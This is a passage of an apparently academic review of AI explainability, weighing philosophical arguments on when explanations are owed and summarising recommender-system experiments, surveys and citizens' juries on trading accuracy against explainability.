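For decisions that do need reasons, such as refusing a loan, Robbins would avoid machine learning because of what he calls a catch-22. An explanation is useful only if a person can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. But someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might consider only college grades and an admission test, but still want machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students. It is also easier to recognise a bad reason than to list every good one in advance. If a loan officer read that an application had failed because the applicant was short, they would know to reject the decision even without a complete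 theory of lending.

The line between harmful and harmless decisions is hard to draw, even in Robbins's own examples. One is software that detects cardiac arrest from emergency calls with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators. Robbins says it can't cause harm, because if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. He acknowledges in a footnote that operators might come to rely on the software and miss cases they would once have caught. He also exempts the program that classifies moles because a malignant label leads only to a biopsy, but this overlooks the possibility that the program labels a malignant mole harmless.

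Shah would require explanations in different cases. In the Stanford HAI article, he says the law should require a causal explanation when AI automatically denies people job interviews, bail, loans or housing. He sees no need for one when a model predicts that a patient will die within 24 hours, because by then it is too late for treatment and the doctor should call the family. The doctor only needs to know that nine of the last ten such predictions were right.

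Shah asks for an explanation when a system refuses a loan but not when it predicts a patient's death, even though death is worse. This makes sense if the need for an explanation depends on the harm it could still prevent rather than on how grave the situation is. The exemption would no longer apply if a hospital began using the same predictions to withdraw treatment, because a wrong prediction could then kill someone.

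Babic and colleagues come closest to proposing a sliding scale. They would not expect reasons for each prediction in high-frequency trading, but they think people may have a right to reasons when a decision distributes something scarce, such as medical care. For cases in between, they suggest providing reasons on request, much as courts hear appeals.

But they want a justification, meaning good moral reasons for a decision, whether or not those reasons played any part in the system's calculation. They compare this to an appeals court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without investigating the judge's private motives. They also imagine a transparent rule for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it gives lower priority to anyone who drives a red sports car. Such a rule could not be justified, even though it would be easy to explain.

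People could therefore demand more justification as the stakes rise without demanding more interpretability. However, a well-justified decision can still have a hidden fault. For example, a doctor could justify the standard dose of capecitabine by pointing out that it is right for most patients, even when that dose will kill the patient being treated.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

Kate Vredenburgh (2022) defends a right to explanation for people affected by decisions. As Buijsman describes it, the right rests on "informed self-advocacy". People need to know how a system of rules works to pursue their goals within it; for example, a loan applicant might pay off a debt before applying again. They also need to know how an institution reached a decision to hold someone accountable for a mistake or an injustice.

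Vredenburgh's argument would apply even if explanations never improved outcomes, so the probability of error matters much less than it does in the expected-cost model. A loan applicant is owed reasons by an accurate lender as well as by a careless one. The stakes still matter, because people rarely need to advocate for themselves over low-stakes outputs such as film recommendations. Seth Lazar makes a related argument about power, which Buijsman also discusses. Lazar holds that those who govern people through AI owe them explanations as a condition of democratic legitimacy, even if the system serves the common good.

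*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* objects that the reasons for wanting a right to explanation call for explanations that are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes instead. If the explanations are that hard to extract, this counts against using opaque systems for such decisions at least as much as it counts against the right.

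A more practical alternative is to tell people about the system as a whole, including its purpose, error rates, known biases and how to appeal. Buijsman has proposed such a scheme, and thinks it lets people challenge the use of a system but gives them little help in challenging a single decision. An applicant may accept that a lender's model is fair and accurate overall and still believe its decision in their case was wrong.

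Robbins doubts that applicants can do much with individual reasons either. Most applicants told that their debts were too high for their income would not know whether the ratio justified a refusal. But they would know whether the lender had the right figures, and could show the reason to an adviser who understood lending. Robbins accepts that explanations can help people contest decisions, and says only that this is a different purpose from giving the system's user control over it.

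### From an accurate system to a good decision

Buijsman tries to answer London, Durán and Jongsma, and Krishnan on their own terms, by assuming that only outcomes matter. In high-risk settings, a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate system improves outcomes only if that person follows it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. In experiments, people often reject good advice from an accurate system, or stop checking a system that seems reliable.

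A calculation with invented numbers shows how much accuracy this can waste. Suppose an opaque tool is correct for 95% of patients, doctors alone are correct for 85%, and the two are never wrong about the same patient. They will disagree about 20% of patients. If the doctors can't tell which answer is right and keep their own in three-quarters of disagreements, their final decisions will be correct 87.5% of the time, which loses most of the tool's advantage. Now suppose a readable tool is correct for only 92% of patients, but lets doctors work out which answer is right in three-quarters of disagreements. Their final decisions will be correct about 94% of the time, so the less accurate tool leads to better decisions.

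The second result depends entirely on the assumption that explanations give doctors that ability, and Buijsman admits the evidence for this is limited. Common explanation methods have made little difference in experiments. Buijsman argues they also failed to improve people's understanding of the systems, so the experiments can't show what real understanding would achieve. That is a fair reading, and a few explanations designed for specific tasks have done better. But a hospital choosing a tool today can use only the explanations that exist, and for many opaque systems those may not help.

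Buijsman's other outcome-based argument is that people need to understand a system to challenge or fix the mistakes that get through. To challenge a decision, they need to see the data it used or know the reasoning behind it, depending on which they dispute. Developers also need to find the cause of a fault to stop it recurring. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, but subtler faults are harder to diagnose from outputs alone. Buijsman concedes that knowing the cause may not lead to a precise repair, because developers can do little to a neural network except retrain it. Researchers have begun to alter specific internal parts of these networks, though not always with the intended results.

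Grote takes a similar view of medical AI in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it may prevent models from working on new patients or doctors from making good decisions with them. Buijsman accepts that such arguments have a limit. If an opaque system still leads to better results, even counting the times people wrongly rely on it or fail to correct it, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain.

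Buijsman therefore stops short of a ban on opaque AI in high-risk settings. People must be able to explain the final decision, and they can sometimes do so without explaining the AI that helped them. Buijsman gives three examples:

- A system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce uncertainty. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they know how to interpret.
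- In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman had further tests.
- A health insurer lets AI approve straightforward claims. Employees assess all the others without AI assistance, so a person can explain every rejection.

On this view, people should avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, because such systems leave them merely checking the machine's answer. Buijsman is concerned with high-risk decisions throughout, so risk acts as a threshold. Above it, the objection is stronger the more closely the output matches the decision. This closeness is a third factor besides risk and opacity, so two equally opaque systems in the same hospital ward could face different requirements.

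The decisions in these examples are still partly opaque. If only the AI flags a scan, nobody may be able to say why the woman needs more tests, although the tests will settle whether she has cancer. In the sepsis case, Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain skilled at deciding which tests a patient needs. If they lose that skill, they may not notice when the system fails to suggest an important test.

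Buijsman's argument also counts against a dosing tool that only outputs a dose for the doctor to approve. A tool that suggested what to check before choosing a dose would be more acceptable, and it might have prompted the doctor to test for DPD. But if it left that test off its list, the doctor could explain every step of the decision and still prescribe a fatal dose.

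## Low-risk systems: studies of satisfaction and good choices

A bad film recommendation does little harm, so explaining recommendations is worthwhile only if it pleases viewers or helps them find films they like. For more than 25 years, researchers have been testing whether explanations do either, mostly with films, books, music and art.

### Seven aims that can conflict

Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims that an explanation can have:

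| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Reveal the system's workings |
| Scrutability | Give users a way to correct the system |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Help users choose things they later find good |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy something |
| Efficiency | Let users decide more quickly |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

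An explanation can serve one aim at the expense of another. A description that makes a dull film sound exciting is persuasive but leads viewers to make worse choices. A full account of the algorithm may make the system more transparent but slow people down.

Effectiveness doesn't require transparency. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that "It is a funny comedy" can help someone decide whether to watch a film, even if the system recommended it because people with similar tastes had liked it. They count such a description as an explanation, although it leaves the system as opaque as before. Much of the research on recommenders is therefore about how to describe a film or a camera, and is less relevant to interpretability than the word "explanation" suggests.

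### Persuading people and helping them choose

In an early experiment, reported in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl compared 21 ways of explaining film recommendations from the site MovieLens by asking people how likely they would be to see the film. A bar chart of ratings from users with similar tastes was the most convincing. People also responded well to explanations that cited the system's past accuracy, similar films they had already rated, or a favourite actor, though reactions to the actor varied a lot. They found statistical correlations hard to understand, and a badly designed explanation could make them less willing to accept a recommendation.

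Wanting to see a film is different from enjoying it. In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tried to measure this difference with books. People rated a book after seeing only the explanation, then rated it again after reading online reviews, which stood in for reading the book. If the explanation was effective, the two ratings should be close. Bar charts of ratings had persuaded people best in the film experiment, but Bilgic and Mooney found that a chart dominated by good ratings was likely to make people overrate a book until they learned more about it.

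Tintarev and Masthoff used the same measure in four experiments with a total of 174 university students and staff. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- A general explanation gave no details of the item. For a film, it might say that the film was in the top 100 on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb).
- A descriptive explanation gave some features of the item, such as a film's genre and director.
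- A personalised explanation gave the features that mattered most to that person, and for films it also related them to the person's tastes, for example by naming a favourite actor.

In the first three experiments, people read Amazon reviews between the two ratings. In the fourth, they watched the films, which were 3 to 30 minutes long. The table gives the average ratings, all on a scale from 1 to 7. It has no figures for the general explanation in the second experiment because most people who saw that explanation dropped out or rushed, and those who remained often gave no opinion.

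| Experiment | Gap between ratings (smaller is better): general | Descriptive | Personalised | Rating of the explanation (higher is better): general | Descriptive | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, reviews (1) | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, reviews (2) | – | 0.96 | 1.33 | – | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras, reviews | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.83 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, watched | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 2.55 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

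In all three experiments with reviews, people liked the personalised explanations best but predicted their own later opinions better from the plain descriptions. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but in the camera experiment the differences between personalised and plain descriptions were statistically significant on both measures. People in that experiment declined to give a first opinion on only 1.6% of cameras with personalised explanations, compared with 16.7% with plain descriptions. Personalisation made them more willing to give an opinion but less accurate at predicting their later one, which would be dangerous in a dosing tool.

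The results changed when people watched the films. People no longer liked personalised explanations best, probably because these often named actors and directors whom few people had heard of. The general explanation now had the smallest gap, although people gave it the lowest ratings. Part of its success may come from the way the gap is calculated, which can make an explanation that tells people almost nothing appear effective. People who saw the general explanation gave no first opinion on 28.9% of films and often chose the middle of the scale for the rest. A first answer of 4, the middle of the scale, can be at most three points out, while a 7 can be six points out.

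Explanations did help people form an opinion. Before watching the short films, people who knew only the title gave no rating 35.6% of the time. This fell to 15.9% once they had read an explanation of any kind.

Tintarev and Masthoff picked the items at random so that the quality of a real recommender's choices would not affect the results. This made the comparison between explanations cleaner, but it also meant the recommendations had no reasoning behind them to understand. The experiments are good evidence that people can like a description without choosing better because of it, but they can't show whether people who understood a real recommender would choose better.

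Some evidence suggests that accuracy matters more for more expensive products. In earlier research, Tintarev and Masthoff found that people minded more when an explanation made them overrate something than when it made them underrate it. Overrating also did more harm for costly purchases such as cameras and holidays than for cheap ones such as films and light bulbs. This agrees with the claim that good explanations are more valuable when the stakes are higher, though the research only covered purchases ranging from light bulbs to holidays.

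### Understanding a real recommender

In *The effects of transparency on trust...*, Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) tested a working program that recommended artworks based on users' ratings of other artworks. Sixty people each used one of three versions. One gave no reasons, another explained why it had chosen each work, and the third showed a certainty rating for its prediction that the user would be interested. People accepted more recommendations when they saw reasons, but they did not trust the system more. The certainty rating affected neither acceptance nor trust.

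Accepting more recommendations helps the user only if the recommendations are good. A companion study, Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008), *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence...*, examined whether people could tell if they were. People's opinions of the system's competence were related to its actual competence when they saw which features of an artwork had led to its recommendation, but not when they saw no reasons.

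"Actual competence" here meant how well the features the system used matched the reasons people gave for liking their favourite works. Tintarev and Masthoff object that this measures how well the system modelled the user's tastes rather than whether explanations led to better choices. The objection is fair, but the result is still closer to what a doctor needs from a dosing tool than the film ratings are, because an explanation that lowers people's opinion of a system when it is doing badly gives them a reason to check its output.

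### How often people want an explanation

These experiments gave participants explanations. In *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) asked whether people wanted explanations from low-cost systems in everyday use, such as Google's suggestions. They first interviewed 21 people and found that people didn't always need an explanation to understand a system, and that viewing one tended to seem like more effort than it was worth. They then had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks. The participants wanted an explanation in only 7% of entries.

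With only 14 people, a few unusual participants could have changed that figure considerably. The figure fits the expected-cost model, but it measures demand for explanations, which is a poor guide to faults that people can't see. Someone who receives slanted search suggestions won't want an explanation of them unless they notice the slant.

Students using tutoring software appear to want explanations more often. Putnam and Conati (2019), in *Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, studied eight university students using a program that gave hints while they solved logic puzzles. An "Explain Hint" button let students say what explanation they would like, although the program didn't provide one. The students responded to 51% of the hints and said they wanted no explanation in fewer than a fifth of those responses. Even if we assume they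 wanted no explanation for the hints they ignored, they wanted one for about two-fifths of all hints, far more than the 7% in the diaries.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Bunt and colleagues, because Putnam and Conati had told students to look at the button at least once, and choosing an explanation from a menu takes less effort than reading one. But a real difference is also plausible, because a student who doesn't understand a hint may make the same mistake in the next puzzle, whereas someone who ignores a search suggestion can just keep typing.

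Surprise also makes people want explanations. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes how Yuan Sun and colleagues invited 227 single people in the US to use a fictitious dating site. Participants read that the site normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then saw two, five or ten. Those who received five trusted the site without an explanation. Those who received ten trusted it more with a simple explanation, while those who received two needed a more detailed one.

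The researchers chose how many picks each person saw, so greater trust did not show that people were judging the site well. People's wish for explanation also changed, although everyone faced much the same system and stakes, so risk and opacity are not the only things that affect it.

A film site can wait for a surprised viewer to ask for an explanation, because a viewer who never asks loses little. If a dosing tool did the same, doctors would be least likely to ask about errors that resemble ordinary doses, as in the capecitabine case.

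### Explanations that people can act on

People may show little demand for explanations partly because most explanations let them do so little. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) interpreted the results of Bunt and colleagues as showing that people have little interest in any explanation when they can't directly control the system's reasoning. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues also doubted that explanations should be as short as possible. They gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper that differed in how much of the system they covered and how accurately they described it.

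In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who received the longest and most accurate explanations achieved three of the four highest scores for understanding, and only they could correctly describe how the system chose songs. The researchers had expected these explanations to overwhelm people. Fuller explanations also seemed more worth the effort of reading. The least accurate explanations, which reduced the system's reasoning to a single feature, were more mentally demanding, and people lost trust in them.

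This result is consistent with the diary study. In this study, a researcher sat with each participant and asked after every song why the system had recommended it, which gave participants a reason to read the explanations that listeners at home don't have. Together, the two studies suggest that a fuller explanation can benefit people who read it, but that few people will read it when only a song is at stake.

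In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested how people react to seeing a system's flaws when they can or can't respond to them. They asked 180 people to imagine sorting their boss's email into messages about hockey and messages about baseball. A model with 76.5% accuracy suggested a category for each of 20 emails and got five wrong. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each suggestion. In addition, some participants could correct the category, some could tell the model which words to look for, and some could do neither.

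Explanations made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use the model. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to frustrate mainly people who couldn't give feedback, but they found no significant evidence of this. Explanations raised frustration whether or not people could give feedback, so those who got explanations but couldn't respond had two separate sources of frustration.

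People's comments suggest they were frustrated because they saw how poor the model was. Among those who saw its words, 81% described the model as not good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't. In a second experiment, 180 other people used a model with 94.4% accuracy. Explanations did not significantly affect frustration, and 80% of people who saw them described the model as good enough, compared with 65% of those who didn't.

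The explanations therefore made a poor model look worse and a good model look better, which is what users need to decide whether to adopt a model. A designer who measured only satisfaction would have removed them from the poor model, where they were most useful. Users here disliked explanations that seem to have helped them judge, whereas people in Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment liked explanations that made their judgments worse.

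However, the explanations didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the poor model was, perhaps because they could see its mistakes themselves. Participants categorized 91% of the emails correctly on their own. A doctor who can't tell whether a dose is right would have to depend much more on the explanation.

Explanations also did little to help people improve the model. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback, corrected categories raised the poor model's accuracy to 83.6% and suggested words to 86.2%. Seeing explanations changed these figures by less than 0.2 percentage points. The task was easy enough that people could correct the system without first understanding it.

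### Explanations written by language models

Older recommenders usually explained their suggestions with a template, such as "this film stars" followed by a name. A language model can write a fluent argument for a film and relate it to what someone has already watched. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, tested such explanations with 759 people in the US. The participants said which popular films they had seen and then received a recommendation with no explanation, a generic explanation, or a "contextualised" one that referred to those films. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the explanations.

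Feng and colleagues found that the contextualised explanations met cognitive needs (transparency, trust and scrutability) and affective needs (persuasiveness and satisfaction) better than the generic ones. People who read the contextualised explanations were also more willing to watch the film. In interviews with 30 participants, references to earlier films often helped, but too much detail felt redundant. The benefits were larger among people who engaged more with the system and already trusted it more.

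The older finding that people like explanations fitted to them seems to hold for explanations from language models. The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations lead to better choices, because nobody watched the films. Feng and colleagues measured effectiveness by asking people whether the text helped them judge how much they would like the film. People in the camera experiment might well have said yes to a similar question about the personalised explanations that misled them.

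Transparency ratings have the same problem. Participants rated whether the text helped them understand the basis for the recommendation. But Feng and colleagues had given the model a film and a viewing history and told it to highlight the film's appeal to someone with that history. They checked that the films existed and had two experts review the quality of the text, but neither check could show that the text gave the real reason for the recommendation. A fluent post hoc explanation may therefore get high transparency ratings even if it is unfaithful.

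Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Silva and colleagues (2024), in which 94 people compared generic and personalised AI-written explanations of film recommendations. Personalisation made the explanations seem more effective when the recommendations were less relevant, and more persuasive when confidence was low. If this result generalises, personalised text influences viewers most when they should be most sceptical.

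Feng and colleagues excluded almost half of the 1,401 people who completed their survey, for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering too fast. Their results therefore describe people who read carefully. Many viewers may not read carefully if the reluctance toward explanations that Bunt and colleagues found in 2012 persists. Only a small share of the chatbot complaints in *Towards Trustworthy AI* were about unexplained or impractical outputs, which suggests that the reluctance does persist, although people can want an explanation without complaining that they didn't get one.

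### When a low-risk system stops being one

A system's errors may stop being minor and recoverable even if nobody changes the system.

A large total of small losses is not always a safety concern. If ten million people each waste an evening they value at $5, they lose $50 million in total, but all of them recover. The concern is greater when the losses fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a fault leads a music service to recommend one group of musicians 20% less often than listeners would like. Listeners hardly notice, but the musicians lose about a fifth of their income from recommendations. Explanations for listeners wouldn't reveal the fault, because each one would give a sensible reason for playing some other song. Someone would have to count recommendations across many listeners and then find out what in the system caused the difference.

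Losses can also add up for one person. The students in Putnam and Conati's study received an average of 8.5 hints in a session, and one bad hint would have wasted a minute or two. But if hints were consistently poorly suited to how a student learns, that student could fall well behind over a school year. Putnam and Conati argue that tutoring systems need more transparency partly because they may have a lasting effect on learning.

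The same output can be harmless to most users and dangerous to a few. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers behind the dating experiment, says in the Penn State article that people who get fewer matches than they expected may think something is wrong with them. For most people that is a brief disappointment, but it could be much worse for someone who is severely depressed. A program that recommends fitness plans may suggest a run that is good for most users but risky for one with a heart condition. The developer often doesn't know who these vulnerable users are, so an explanation designed for the average user may leave out what vulnerable users most need to know, such as whether the program took their health into account.

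People may also use a system for something it wasn't built to do. The software in Putnam and Conati's study continually classifies students as likely to learn a lot or a little, using patterns it found in the behaviour of 110 earlier users. One sign of a weak learner is frequently resetting the puzzle. A wrong classification does little damage when the software uses it to choose hints. If a university used the same classification to decide who could take an advanced course, a student might lose a place for resetting puzzles too often, and would have good reason to want to know the rule. Similarly, an email sorter with 94.4% accuracy misplaces about one message in 18, which would be tolerable in the boss's inbox but not in a clinic that relied on it to separate urgent messages from routine ones.

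With those systems, an institution would have to decide on the new use, and somebody could reassess the risk then. Users can put a general-purpose assistant to a new use without any such decision or reassessment. A user can ask it to recommend a comedy and, in the same conversation, ask whether it is safe to drink wine with a new prescription. If the user has learned from film recommendations to ask for reasons only when an answer is surprising, they may not check a wrong answer that sounds ordinary.

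## Surveys and citizens' juries: what people want as the stakes rise

Studies of film recommenders and puzzle hints can't show whether people want explanations more when errors do more harm, because errors in these systems do so little harm. Surveys can cover a much wider range of stakes, because researchers can describe a decision without exposing anyone to it. Most find that people want explanations more as the stakes rise. But when people have to choose between an explanation and a more accurate system, they often choose accuracy, even for life-and-death decisions.

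### How important people say explanations are

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with a total of 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first, 170 Americans each read 20 randomly chosen descriptions of AI applications and rated how important it was that the AI was explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). "Explainable" meant that someone could explain the decision in non-technical terms. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

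Half the participants read about AI that made recommendations to a person, and the other half read about AI that made the decision itself. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. If Buijsman is right that opacity matters more the closer an output is to the final decision, we would expect a difference. However, each participant saw only one version, so they may not have thought about whether the person or the AI was deciding.

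Nussberger and colleagues sorted these applications into low, medium and high stakes themselves, after collecting the ratings. For two larger surveys, nine people who didn't know the hypotheses did the sorting. In a representative US sample of 258 people, medium-stakes applications scored 0.93 points higher than low-stakes ones, and high-stakes applications scored 1.49 points higher. The differences were almost the same among 246 people in the UK, at 0.95 and 1.52. Ratings rose at both steps, which looks more like a sliding scale than a single threshold, though three levels of stakes are too few to tell much about how ratings rise.

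High-stakes applications also differ from low-stakes ones in other ways; many, for example, distribute something scarce. Nussberger and colleagues therefore had 84 people rate four versions of each of five applications: allocating vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing standby passengers for a flight. In the vaccine versions, the flu was either mild or deadly, and the supply was either plentiful or very limited. High stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, whether or not the other was present. This is good evidence that stakes affect what people say they want, but everyone saw all four versions, which probably encouraged them to rate them differently.

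A more recent survey found a similar pattern. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI. One could not accurately explain its outputs, one explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one explained them accurately and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". Most respondents chose the AI with human-like reasoning for medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Respondents were least likely to have a preference when the AI would forecast the weather or schedule meetings.

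That description makes the human-like AI sound appealing, and choosing it reflects both a wish for explanation and a wish for familiar reasoning. But participants also rated individual qualities of AI for self-driving cars and kidney allocation. Over half called truthful explanations and easily understood explanations essential or very desirable. Participants valued these qualities more when the stakes were high.

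Survey respondents can call an explanation important without giving anything up to get one. In the representative US survey, they rated the importance of explanations at 3.70 on average, well above "moderately important", but people who kept a diary of their everyday software use wanted an explanation in only 7% of entries.

### Whether people want explanations to catch errors

Nussberger and colleagues asked 261 Americans to rate the importance of explanations for models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. People rated explanations as only slightly less important for more accurate models, and the average rating never fell below 3.72. If people wanted explanations only to catch errors, the ratings should have differed much more. A model that is right 60% of the time makes four times as many errors as one that is right 90% of the time, so in the expected-cost model, an explanation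 that catches the same share of errors would prevent four times as much loss.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) found much the same among 1,919 US job seekers. Each person chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which protections they offered, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

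| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A person decides after AI makes suggestions, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Applicants can have a person review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
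| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

An explanation had less than half the effect of the fall in wrongful rejections. Its effect was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The change stayed within the five percentage points that Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

Applicants didn't value an explanation or a human review more when the error rate was higher. Perhaps they never expected an explanation to correct errors, since it can't reverse a rejection by itself, but a human review can reverse one. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value such features partly as a sign of respect, though they can't rule out that people doubted a review would work in a system that made so many mistakes.

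In the expected-cost model, much of what these people wanted from an explanation seems to belong to *s*, the direct benefit to the person, rather than to *pqL*, the loss the explanation prevents. This fits poorly with the claim that explanation becomes a safety matter as the stakes rise. People may want explanations more when decisions are serious, without expecting the explanations to make those decisions safer.

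### When an explanation costs accuracy

Nussberger and colleagues also tested how people trade accuracy against explainability. They gave 112 people a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI to a "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable" one. On average, people preferred accuracy, and their preference was stronger when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce.

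The same pattern appeared among 1,344 people who each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, but the effect of stakes was now extremely small. The overall lean towards accuracy was modest in both studies, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied), so many people must have leaned towards explanation. This is surprising, since an AI that is never right is useless however well it explains itself. The preference for accuracy may even be overstated, because the instructions defined accuracy as making fewer "mistakes".

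People can value explanations most when the stakes are high, and also be most willing to give them up then, without being inconsistent. High stakes also make a better model more valuable, so someone who expects that model to prevent more errors can reasonably want both the model and an explanation, and choose the model if they can't have both. London's argument for accurate but unexplained treatments relies on the same expectation.

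Survey participants answer such questions in minutes, but van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied people who had five days. In 2019, organisers in Manchester and Coventry each brought together a citizens' jury of 18 people, chosen to resemble the English population. The jurors heard from expert witnesses, discussed the evidence and voted on three systems:

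- System A explained its reasoning fully but was less accurate than a human expert.
- System B was as accurate as an expert, and people could tell which factors mattered but not how they mattered.
- System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

The jurors voted separately on diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, recruiting staff, and a criminal justice decision that involved predicting reoffending.

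| Scenario | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% | 28% |
| Kidney transplant | 3% | 6% | 92% | 36% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% | 67% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% | 72% |

For stroke diagnosis and kidney transplants, jurors emphasised saving lives and not wasting organs. They thought that a transplant patient mainly needed to know that there was a match, and one group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". They also noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke.

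For recruitment, jurors saw less need for accuracy because there may be no single best person for a job, and wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they thought reasons could help with rehabilitation and allow a conversation between the offender and the authorities. Some doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. Jurors worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in stroke diagnosis, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge the bias. But others pointed out that people are biased too, and hoped that AI might correct for it.

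With only 36 jurors, the smaller differences are unreliable. For recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke survivors. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from rejected applicants or offenders. This may have made the importance of accuracy more vivid in the health scenarios. But most of the jurors had been recruited through a job website, so they may have found it especially easy to imagine being a rejected applicant.

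### Diagnosing a patient and judging a person

Even with these problems, the juries' findings are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that people need more interpretability as risk rises. The jurors cared much more about explanations for a rejected applicant than for a stroke patient, even though a missed stroke can kill someone and a wrongly rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere. Both the kind of decision and its stakes mattered to them.

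One difference between stroke diagnosis and recruitment is whether there is a right answer. A patient has either had a stroke or not, and doctors can often find out later whether the diagnosis was correct. In recruitment, people may disagree about what makes a good employee, so a system can score well on past decisions and still choose badly. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. When people can't agree on what counts as an error, they learn less from an accuracy figure and more from the reasons for a decision.

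This explanation seems better than the idea that people care less about accuracy when AI judges a person. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), people weighed accuracy against fairness rather than against explanation. Of 99 people who considered a prison scenario, 45 chose a highly biased system that made no errors, and 10 chose an unbiased system that made many. The results for mortgages and insurance were similar. Participants were told to assume perfect accuracy, the assumption that some jurors doubted.

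People also differ in what they can do with the reasons for a decision. A rejected applicant who knows the reasons can gain experience or correct a mistake in their record, but a stroke patient can't do much with the reasons for a diagnosis. The jurors' arguments here resemble Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation.

Whether people wanted explanations for kidney allocation depended largely on whether they were asked to give up accuracy for them. Kidney allocation involves high stakes and a scarce resource, the two conditions under which Nussberger and colleagues found that people valued explanations most. Most people wanted explanations when Keswani and colleagues held accuracy equal, but 33 of the 36 jurors gave up the explanation when it meant a less accurate match.

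The jurors might well have chosen an unexplained dosing tool if it was the most accurate, since choosing a drug dose is more like diagnosing a stroke than recruiting staff. But they were asked how much an explanation mattered to the person affected, not to the doctor. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, although it didn't ask them to give up any accuracy. Doctors are often responsible for the final decision and may have to defend it. One juror wrote that, without reasons, doctors "would sometimes incorrectly follow the machine's advice".

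### How opacity ranks among other worries

People rarely bring up explanations on their own, though they may say explanations matter when a researcher asks. *Towards Trustworthy AI* covers about 53,000 Reddit posts and comments on seven chatbots, written between late 2022 and mid-2025. Unexplained or impractical outputs made up only 1.23% of complaints. On average, problems with validity and reliability, such as wrong answers, made up 61.3% of the risks reported for each chatbot. One user thought most people would rather have a summary than the full reasoning, and another preferred not to know the chatbot's "true form".

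The 1.23% figure is probably too low. A language model sorted the complaints, and it put 87% of a test sample in the same category as the researchers, which leaves a lot of room for error in such a small category. A separate category for accountability and transparency averaged 16.1%, and some of those complaints may also have been about opacity. More importantly, the figure, like the diary study, misses faults that nobody noticed. People who do notice a wrong answer will probably complain about the error, even if opacity made it harder to catch.

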